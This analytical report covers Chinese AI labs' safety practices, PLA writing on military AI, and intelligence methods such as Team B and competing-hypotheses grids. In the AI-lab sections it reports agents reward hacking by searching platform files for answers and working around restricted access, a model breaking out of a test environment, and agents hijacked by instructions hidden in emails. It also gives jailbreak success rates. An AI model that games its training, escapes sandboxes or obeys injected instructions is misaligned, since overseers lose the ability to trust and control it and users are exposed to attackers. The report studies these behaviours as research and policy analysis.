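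A developer can monitor a model on its own servers and cut off people who misuse it. It can't do this once they have downloaded the weights, as Z.ai acknowledged. People with the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, so an open-weight developer has to do nearly all its safety work before release. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. An American who expects Z.ai to do the same will be disappointed, but registration can't restrain people who already have the weights.

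By that standard the delay was a real but limited precaution. Nathan Lambert guessed that Z.ai usually releases a model within days of finishing it, so two weeks was noticeably longer than usual. Z.ai also published the model's hacking scores, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. But it set the approximate length of the delay in advance, which suggests it was giving defenders a head start rather than deciding whether to release the weights.

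Z.ai had also helped to create the danger by training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. The model's score for exploiting them more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page when he warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a few weeks earlier.

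### Moonshot removes hacking data

In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out offensive operations in their tests. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that outside researchers said in August that K3 had broken out of a test environment, and that Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions.

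Moonshot took more care over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The company removed hacking-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. This suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because someone who strips out the refusals still has a model that never learned the material, and would have to train it further themselves.

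AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's own measurements. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The filtering therefore had some effect, but the new model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, the rule allows Moonshot to release a stronger hacking model each time an American company builds one.

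Eight days before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have filtered its training data before then, but officials had been discussing export controls since at least June. Worry about misuse, the July test results and the coming rules could each have prompted the decision.

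### ByteDance's department and DeepSeek's paper

English headlines about ByteDance's safety team in October stressed that it was new and was hiring 10 researchers. A short Chinese report by 吕 (2026), *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, shows that it was partly a reorganisation. ByteDance was moving its existing Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff into the department, so the team would be larger than the 10 recruits. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit. The department's work includes making agents safer and guarding against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reporting directly to Wu could give Yan influence over releases, but the report doesn't mention any power to delay one.

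This department is easy to confuse with the AI data and safety department that ByteDance reportedly formed in August. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the August department grew out of a data team. It finds, generates and cleans training data and checks its quality. None of these tasks concerns dangerous abilities, despite the word "safety" in the department's name.

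Some of the most informative evidence about DeepSeek comes from a paper on computing infrastructure that the company released in September. The 31-page paper, whose more than 130 authors include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes DSec, the platform on which the company trains and tests AI agents. One section covers reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. According to 金融界's *DeepSeek新论文介绍智能体训练评测沙箱平台DSec，披露智能体会通过非预期渠道获取答案* (2026), agents searched the platform's own files for leftover answers. After DeepSeek restricted access, some tried to reach protected files by another route.

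DeepSeek concluded that no single mechanism would prevent all such behaviour. It monitors agents for new tricks, tightens access and reduces the reward for deception. It acknowledges that these measures solve only some of the problems. The 金融界 article is an AI-generated summary, so the technical details are worth checking against the paper, but DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) confirms the main point. Someone looking for a DeepSeek safety framework would probably miss this work because it appears in a paper about servers.

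DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to do this work, because an agent that cheats in training learns less about the task. The work is still relevant to safety, but it is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than a measure that makes a product less useful. Z.ai has tackled the same problem by checking its automatic graders and using only those that accept a correct solution and reject an unfinished one. Other companies have made less progress. CMLKevin and Sun report that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released for one model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to the code.

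### The claim that DeepSeek agents are 12 times as likely to obey an attacker

The summary of *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, states that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The figure comes from a test that CAISI published on 30 September 2025, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI.)

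The test measured agent hijacking. A user gives an agent an ordinary task, and an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. The testers check whether the agent abandons the user's task and obeys the attacker. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI's evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The figure of 12 is an average that compares agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, with the American "frontier" models it tested. The announcement doesn't specify which of the four counted as frontier. It also gives only the ratio and not the underlying rates, which could be 60% and 5% or 12% and 1%.

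R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and DeepSeek had released V4 before *Red Lines* appeared. By using the present tense, *Red Lines* turned a result about one older model into a claim about all agents built on DeepSeek. Newer ones might be just as easy to hijack, but the 2025 test can't show whether they are. Many readers will also take "follow malicious instructions" to mean helping a criminal who asks, which CAISI tested separately. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

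Nor does the result apply to every Chinese company. CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from July 2026, is more mixed:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| New hijacking attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with the most effective public jailbreak |
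| 10 tasks in building exploits, with no stated malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than American ones |

Z.ai would look careful in a summary that quoted only the refused hacking requests, and reckless in one that quoted only the exploit tasks.

The American models also had an advantage in these safeguard tests. CAISI ran them with the filters their developers add for the public, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra protection. That is the right comparison for a company deciding which model to run on its own servers. It is less fair as a judgement of Z.ai's effort, because CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service and noted that the results there might differ.

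American testers are not alone in finding such weaknesses. CAICT's 2025 tests of Chinese coding models pointed the same way, as Concordia AI reported.

### The Chinese case for open weights

Chinese developers argue that open weights can make people safer. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and that there must be "an open shield" too. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Moonshot argues that downloadable models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

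After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A model that helps with exploits looks bad in CAISI's table, but it can also be useful to a defender, so a low refusal rate isn't always a sign of carelessness.

But attackers get the same model, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The neglected systems in Moonshot's argument are probably the slowest to get repairs. The model protects defenders best if they get it before attackers do, with enough time to repair the flaws it finds. A two-week lead may be enough for a large software company but not for a hospital with old equipment.

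Companies and the government also have reasons for favoring open or closed models that have little to do with safety. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that, according to Moonshot's technicians, the company's researchers preferred open release because of what it let them build, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open weights benefit Beijing by helping the domestic chip industry and spreading Chinese technical standards to developing countries. A Tsinghua CISS discussion in August covered how far open models are global public goods and what new security risks they bring as they become better agents.

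Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Chinese officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is a reasonable inference, since officials allowed all three releases. But the inference would be stronger if they had approved the releases after a review, and no public evidence shows whether they tested the models for dangerous abilities beforehand.

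### What the companies do not publish

Several facts that would help an outsider judge these companies are missing from their announcements and the reports about them:

- **Z.ai:** what its partners found in the two-week review of GLM-5.3, and whether any result would have led it to keep the weights.
- **Moonshot:** the questions in its hacking benchmark, and the version of K3.1 Pro trained without filtering.
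- **ByteDance:** the new department's total staff and budget, and whether it can stop a release.
- **DeepSeek:** how often its agents cheat, and how much its countermeasures reduce the cheating.

It would be a mistake to fill these gaps by assuming either the worst or that careful work is going on out of sight. Outsiders can fill some of them by testing the models. Anyone with enough computing power can download K3 and run hacking tests on it, and can run the same tests on K3.1 Pro if Moonshot published its weights as planned. ByteDance keeps some of its models closed, so outsiders can test those only through the service the company chooses to offer.

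## Reading Chinese military writing on AI

To learn how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, thinks about AI, outsiders rely heavily on what its officers and engineers publish, because outsiders can't download and test a Chinese military AI system as they can an open-weight model. Much of that writing concerns 智能化 (literally "making intelligent"), usually translated as "intelligentization".

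Intelligentization is the third of three overlapping stages in the PLA's modernisation, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study. Mechanization (机械化) means acquiring weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization (信息化) means using information technology to collect data from those weapons and connect them. Intelligentization adds AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and let some weapons operate by themselves. In 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization, and he wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

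### Whether the PLA has defined it

Bresnick (CSET, 2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, wrote that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and that its definitions were "purposefully vague". Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But a textbook can make an idea standard in officers' education without settling what it means, and Bresnick still described the PLA's definitions as vague four years after the textbook came out.

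More recent evidence supports Bresnick. New PLA regulations on military theory took effect on 1 March 2026. The PLA hasn't released the full text, so *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) reconstructs the contents from official announcements and newspaper articles. The regulations instruct researchers to study the "winning mechanisms" (制胜机理) of intelligentized warfare, which suggests that the theory is unfinished. In July Xi told the Politburo to "gradually build an intelligent military system", but the state news agency's account, as relayed in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), doesn't define the term.

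There still seems to be no public official definition, though the PLA may have a secret one. Anyone who quotes "the PLA's definition" is probably quoting one author.

Official English translations of Chinese military writing need checking against the Chinese, and so do specialists' translations. China's 2019 defence white paper says in English that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon", but the Chinese phrase, 初现端倪, means that its first signs have already appeared. Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, also objected in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* to the words just before this, which describe war as evolving "towards informationized warfare". Dahm thought the Chinese described an evolution within informatized warfare, but 向信息化战争演变 does mean "evolving towards informatized warfare", so the official translators were right about that part.

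### What three studies found

CNA, whose analysts had read Admiral Gorshkov's articles in the 1970s, was among the first to study this literature systematically, in Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*. The CSET and RAND studies followed, with different kinds of text:

| Study | Texts | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan (CNA) | 52 articles, 2017–20 | 69% from *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper |
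| Bresnick (CSET) | 130 journal articles, 2020–22, including 59 on obstacles | Of the 59, 20 by PLA authors, 16 by the defence industry and 12 by civilian academics |
| Wang and colleagues (RAND) | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus news media |

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that Chinese military writers were debating intelligent warfare and had no agreed doctrine or definition. Most wanted people to stay in control of it, but a minority expected fully autonomous war.

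Bresnick looked for what Chinese experts thought was going wrong. Most believed the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an overstatement. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China hadn't fought a war for more than four decades and so had little combat data for training AI.

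Many of these experts also distrusted the technology. They worried that nobody could explain an AI system's recommendations, that it might attack civilians or friendly troops, and that losing control of it could escalate a conflict. These worries would surprise an American who imagines Chinese officers eager to hand decisions to machines.

By 2024 the research had become more specific. Wang and colleagues found that most of it aimed to improve "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Engineers were working on recognising radar signals, tracking ships, guiding missiles and coordinating swarms of drones. Two writers from an air defence brigade imagined a system that would publish a list of targets and let AI assign a weapon to each. They called this 派单, the word Chinese delivery apps use for assigning orders to drivers.

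Authors still complained about scarce data and warned that officers didn't understand AI well enough, that an enemy could feed it fake signals, and that commanders might stop looking at anything the system didn't show them.

The RAND and CSET studies disagree about how much Chinese military writing on AI addresses escalation. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and suggested that these might be blind spots. But most of the scholars Bresnick cited feared that AI would make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain.

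The choice of journals probably explains much of the difference, though opinion may also have changed. Bresnick's sample included articles on strategy and ethics, some of them by civilian scholars. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and journals like these, in any country, would rarely publish an essay on nuclear crises. Wang and colleagues themselves say that PLA researchers may discuss these subjects in secret or leave them to civilians.

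### What "human control" means

Officially, the PLA maintains that people will stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for combinations of keywords. The number asserting that a human commander has final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while AI coverage in general grew 2.6-fold. Lim didn't judge each article by hand, so the figures measure how often the newspaper used this language. Lim notes that they establish the PLA's authorised position but can't show what officers privately believe.

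The US Army's training command interprets Chinese intentions very differently. Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger* quotes its view that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA and want "to remove the individual soldier from the decision-making process". Lim also suspects that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most experienced generals, leaving only Xi and one career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. But this explanation is an inference about Xi's motives, and the newspaper's statements suggest the opposite.

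A *PLA Daily* article from 12 November 2026 could be quoted on either side of the debate over whether the Chinese military intends to keep humans in control of AI. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the characteristics of combat systems' evolution towards intelligentization"), Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng write that people now approve each step "in the loop", will move to supervising "on the loop", and may finally be "out of the loop" (人在环外). But in the next sentence they describe people as designers of the rules and "final arbiters" (最终裁决者). They later warn of arms races and loss of control (失控), and call for humans to keep the final right of control.

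They can hold both views because commanders would set the rules of engagement and the limits of each unit's authority in advance. Many small "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then act within those limits, without a person approving every strike. Dahm found a similar idea in 2020, that the PLA could build command into the design of its systems and plans. Someone who reads a Chinese promise of human control as a promise that a person will authorise each attack may therefore be projecting. Negotiators who want that promise would need to put it in the text.

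### Looking for the Pentagon in Chinese plans

Dahm noticed that American analysts often concentrate on autonomous weapons that destroy enemy forces, as American military thinking does. The Chinese writers he read put more emphasis on paralysing the enemy's information networks, which might make it unnecessary to destroy most of its forces. An analyst who looked only for a Chinese equivalent of each American drone programme could miss Chinese work on jamming, deception and cyberattack.

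Dahm's contrast can also be overstated. Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's interests in AI did not differ markedly from those of other militaries, and that most of the research was about weapons. But they had set out to study kill chains and logistics, and largely left propaganda and psychological warfare to earlier RAND work. Neither study is a good basis for generalizing about how Chinese officers think.

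Chinese military writers read American military theory closely and borrow its terms, which makes it tempting to map their concepts onto American ones. They often refer to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of decision-making. Dahm compared the PLA's idea of "ubiquitous networks" to Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for networks that commanders can quickly rearrange. The comparison helps American readers understand the Chinese concept, but it doesn't show that China has a matching programme with a budget and a delivery date.

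### The "internal report" that anyone could read

The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's emphasis on air war with stealth, drones and advanced technology. It quoted the report's description of future air warfare as "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized aerial combat". A reader might reasonably have thought the report was a leaked plan.

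The same story says that the text wasn't internal but appeared the previous September in *Liberation Army News*, another English name for *PLA Daily*. Chai Shan wrote it under the title "How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?" Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air*, which discusses an earlier article by Chai, describes Chai as a frequent contributor to the newspaper's Military Forum pages "whose affiliation is unclear". So we don't know whether Chai plans air operations, teaches or simply writes.

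The article is still useful evidence. Jamestown treats Military Forum as a good guide to ideas that the Central Military Commission has approved for circulation, and the US Air Force institute that translated the 2025 article thought it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". Dahm more cautiously calls such articles "far from authoritative guidance", though they have the military's tacit endorsement. On either view, the article is good evidence that a PLA author may publicly predict this kind of war, but not that the PLA has decided to fight it.

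One passage in the story may combine both errors. The Washington Times lists "decision-centric warfare" and "mosaic warfare" among the new kinds of warfare the PLA is developing. Both are American concepts, so Chai may have been describing what the United States was doing. Someone who reads Chinese could quickly check this in the original.

An article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian deserves more weight because Zhu heads the PLA's Army Engineering University and was writing in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal. According to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA (2026) published in Ukrainian, Zhu wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. This wording has been translated at least twice, and the Chinese term behind "automate" could mean "assist".

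An article in a leading military journal is not doctrine, even if a general wrote it. The Strategist's *China military watch* explains that the Party first sets a general theory of war, and the Central Military Commission then develops strategy from it. The commission and the Academy of Military Sciences then write the concepts and doctrine for how the PLA should fight. Articles in the official press contribute ideas to that last stage, many of which are presumably never adopted.

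### Writing to persuade, and what stays secret

Chinese officers write partly to persuade each other. Dahm observed that authors cited American and Russian progress to make Chinese investment seem urgent, so an admission that China is behind may also be a request for money. Other authors have reason to hide problems, since, as Bresnick notes, openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore treated recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness, which is sensible, although some recommendations may not reflect one.

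The PLA also complains about this literature. Tang quotes *PLA Daily* criticising researchers who set their own agendas, look for quick results and exaggerate their achievements. Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, finds that the newspaper itself is often vague.

Much of the most useful material is never published. Authors outside the PLA may not know about sensitive projects, and those inside may not have permission to write about them. Even for published articles, Wang and colleagues sometimes had only the abstract because the journal didn't put its articles online. They also found no articles on making military AI politically reliable, although Chinese regulators worry a great deal about the output of civilian chatbots. The PLA may assume that any system it uses will meet the Party's requirements.

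Tang concludes from the unfinished state of PLA theory that China probably has no clear plans for military operations, including an invasion of Taiwan, for at least one or two years. Unfinished theory is weak evidence of this, since a government may decide to fight before its theorists are ready.

### What contracts and exercises add

Military writing shows what people are thinking about, which may be years ahead of anything soldiers use. Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate several systems in combat. By contrast, PLA units in several regions reported using AI to manage warehouses. AI may be further along in logistics than in combat, or the PLA may just be more willing to discuss logistics.

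Procurement records are better evidence of priorities than essays, because a unit that asks for bids has decided that it wants something. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI used in command, communications, intelligence and targeting. A request doesn't show that a supplier delivered a working system, however, and the most secret purchases are unlikely to appear in public.

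Displays of equipment can be hard to interpret. Before Beijing's military parade in September 2025, state media advertised a "high degree of intelligentization". According to Wang and colleagues, the examples in the *People's Daily* included unmanned combat systems, but also simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for tracking the equipment. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) noted that weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" built on its existing drones and missiles, and that outsiders could not easily tell how sophisticated the advertised weapons were.

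Tests and exercises provide better evidence if outsiders can see what happened. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200. The drones flew in formation and divided reconnaissance tasks among themselves. The test goes beyond the concepts in the journals, but PLA researchers are still working on the problems of jamming and disrupted communications. An exercise in which a swarm kept working while another unit jammed its signals would be much stronger evidence that the PLA could use one in a war.

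## Testing an assessment for projection

An assessment of Chinese AI can cite good sources and still rest on a guess about what an American would do in China's place. Such guesses are easy to miss because analysts seldom write "we would". They write that Beijing "must know" something, or that no serious company would do something else. Five checks can help to find them:

1. **Mark every step that rests on "we would".** Rewrite the step in those words and see whether the argument survives without it. In the Cuba estimate of 1962, the step was that Soviet leaders must know how Americans would react to missiles there.
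2. **State the rival hypothesis** in terms that someone who believes it would accept.
3. **Ask what evidence would separate the two.** Evidence that fits both equally well is no help, however striking it is.
4. **Have a reader of the original language challenge the key passages.** Ask for the best case that the translation misleads, which is a harder question than whether it is correct.
5. **Record a dated forecast and score it later.** The forecast needs a probability and an outcome that other people can check.

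No experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence. Looking for mirror imaging also has its own risk, as a group of Americans showed in 1976 when they accused the CIA of it.

### Team B

In the mid-1970s President Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers believed that official estimates had understated the Soviet nuclear build-up. George Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to let outsiders examine the same secret data as the government's analysts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), there were three outside panels, two of which studied technical questions. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third, which was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and studied Soviet aims.

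Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) called mirror imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding. Government analysts had good technical data on Soviet weapons but interpreted that data using American ideas. Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B argued from Soviet doctrine and behaviour that those leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

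Team B's criticism of method had some merit. The Senate committee found that the group had made valid points, especially on technical questions, and that the official estimate discussed Soviet aims too briefly to be useful. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, recalled that earlier estimates had wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, and then that they were unlikely to build many more. Team B also rejected the idea that Soviet programmes were mostly reactions to American ones, and later evidence supports this. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) traces the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry.

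But Podvig's evidence contradicts Team B's main conclusion. He compared American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. In the table, accuracy is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first missiles with several independently aimed warheads | About 470 metres before Team B, about 400 afterwards | 650–700 metres |
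| Accuracy of the improved versions | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Blast pressure that missile silos could withstand (pounds per square inch) | 5,000, or even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 at most |
| Warheads on land-based missiles in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | Plans for 6,200–6,500 |

Team B wasn't responsible for all of these errors. The original figure of 470 metres already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but the government's analysts made the estimate worse after Team B's review. By Podvig's calculation, Soviet missiles in 1991 could barely do what American intelligence had said they could do ten years earlier.

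Podvig also found nothing in the documents to suggest that the Soviets were aiming for a first strike. They had worked on guided warheads, which would have made their missiles much more accurate, but didn't deploy them in that period. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study showing that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Official ideology held that the country could survive one, but nobody in the leadership believed it. Former officials have reason to portray themselves as peaceful, but Podvig's documents are consistent with their account. William Burr of the National Security Archive concluded from the interviews that the CIA's analysts had also misunderstood Soviet thinking.

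Team B went wrong partly because of how the organisers set it up. They picked people known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat, gave them twelve weeks, and asked whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than estimated. Nobody set up a panel to argue that the aims were less ambitious. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a review of past mistakes should use people who had disagreed with them. That is a fair reason to include dissenters, but a panel of only dissenters can show that a case exists without showing that it is better than the alternatives.

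The theory was also very hard to disprove. Team B believed that Soviet leaders were cautious when the balance of power was against them and would act boldly once it favoured them. It could therefore treat boldness as confirmation of aggressive aims without counting caution as evidence of limited ones. Team B had replaced projection with an assumption of hostility, which is a form of assumed difference. An analyst could use the same reasoning to treat Chinese silence about AI risk as recklessness and Chinese warnings about it as deception.

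The National Institute for Public Policy still defends Team B. In 2025 it republished excerpts with an introduction warning that mirror imaging continues to distort American assessments. The introduction may well be right, but it doesn't mention what the Soviet records showed. The committee wanted to keep using outside critics but choose them from a wide range of opinion. Wallop preferred several competing teams, each making the best case it could. Either approach would have been harder to steer than a single team whose members shared the same view.

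### Whether a grid of hypotheses helps

Heuer, who described mirror imaging for CIA analysts, also devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method for comparing explanations. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates each cell from −2 (the evidence is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then drops evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings, and judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

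Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) pointed out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. Suppose five pieces of evidence give one hypothesis ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so ACH ranks the second higher, even though four of the five pieces strongly support the first.

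American and British intelligence agencies recommend ACH, but researchers have seldom tested it. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the best test on working analysts. Fifty people from a British intelligence organisation had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. Half of them, chosen at random, had just learned ACH and had to use it. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about one in four. Only five ACH users followed the method's scoring rule. Three took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 in the other group, perhaps because ACH gives no guidance on this.

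Mandel and his colleagues analysed the same experiment and found one benefit of ACH. Its users were much better at judging which characteristics helped tell the tribes apart. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other group. But this didn't make their final answers more accurate.

Other experiments with ACH have also been discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates criminal cases with vague evidence and informants of varying reliability. ACH users' probabilities were no more consistent than those of people who used no technique. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the ACH grid on 161 university students and staff.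 The ACH layout did not reduce confirmation bias, defined here as relying only on evidence that supports a hypothesis. Putting the hypotheses down the side instead of across the top did reduce it. Dhami and colleagues also describe a trial with 191 law students in which ACH made no difference, and found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts didn't show the bias in the first place.

None of these experiments measured projection. They used puzzles or invented cases that didn't require participants to work out what a foreign government wanted. They give no reason to trust ACH's totals, but the result on useful evidence suggests that a grid may help with the third check, finding what would separate two explanations. A grid can't help with an explanation that nobody thought to include.

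Some simpler methods have done better. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged all 50 sets, which cut the average error by 61%. Part of the gain was mechanical, since averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, which it did not do for random numbers. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts gave more consistent probabilities immediately after a brief lesson. Neither method would remove an assumption that every analyst shares. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should test such methods in experiments and forecasting tournaments instead of assuming that any structured technique is better than none.

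### Is Chinese talk of AI safety staged for foreigners?

Thomas Mahnken, the historian of interwar intelligence, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026) quotes him and then describes what three Chinese scientists have said about those risks: Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found the field in China.

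Someone who accepts that the conversation exists can still suspect that it is a show for foreigners. There are at least three rival explanations: the scientists may be sincerely worried, they may want to be seen among the world's far-sighted experts, or they may be saying what officials want to hear. The ratings in this grid are judgements, and another assessor might change some.

| Evidence | Staged for foreigners | Sincere worry | Status | Official favour |
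|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the statements were in Chinese, many to Chinese audiences | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Huang co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021, before ChatGPT | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Zhou's laboratory does a lot of safety research | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Huang's institute does little | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Huang signed an international letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
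| Zhang calls for international cooperation | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−4** | **−1** | **−2** | **−2** |

The last piece of evidence fits every explanation, so it can be dropped. The first is the strongest evidence against staging. Many of the statements came from speeches in China that nobody promoted in English, so it is unlikely that they were meant to impress Americans. This doesn't count against the other two cynical explanations, because a scientist could use the same speeches to seek status at home or to reach Chinese officials. Early or substantial work counts against status-seeking, which is more plausible when someone took up the subject recently and has little to say about it.

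The result is less secure than a gap of two or three points suggests. The three scientists were chosen partly because Western media had covered them less than some others. Scientists who are better known abroad may speak to foreigners more often, so the first rating might need to be −1 for Chinese scientists in general. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes many of its assessments in English, so its research could be rated 0 against staging. With both changes, staging would score −2, tied with status and official favour.

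Staging is therefore a poor explanation for these three men. Sheehan and Singer's view that TC260 wrote its risk framework mainly for Chinese readers suggests the same is true for officials. But sincerity leads the other explanations by only one point, which is too little to rely on. ACH also treats the hypotheses as exclusive, but a scientist can worry about AI and enjoy the attention that comes from saying so. Zhang has a possible motive that the grid omits, since he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

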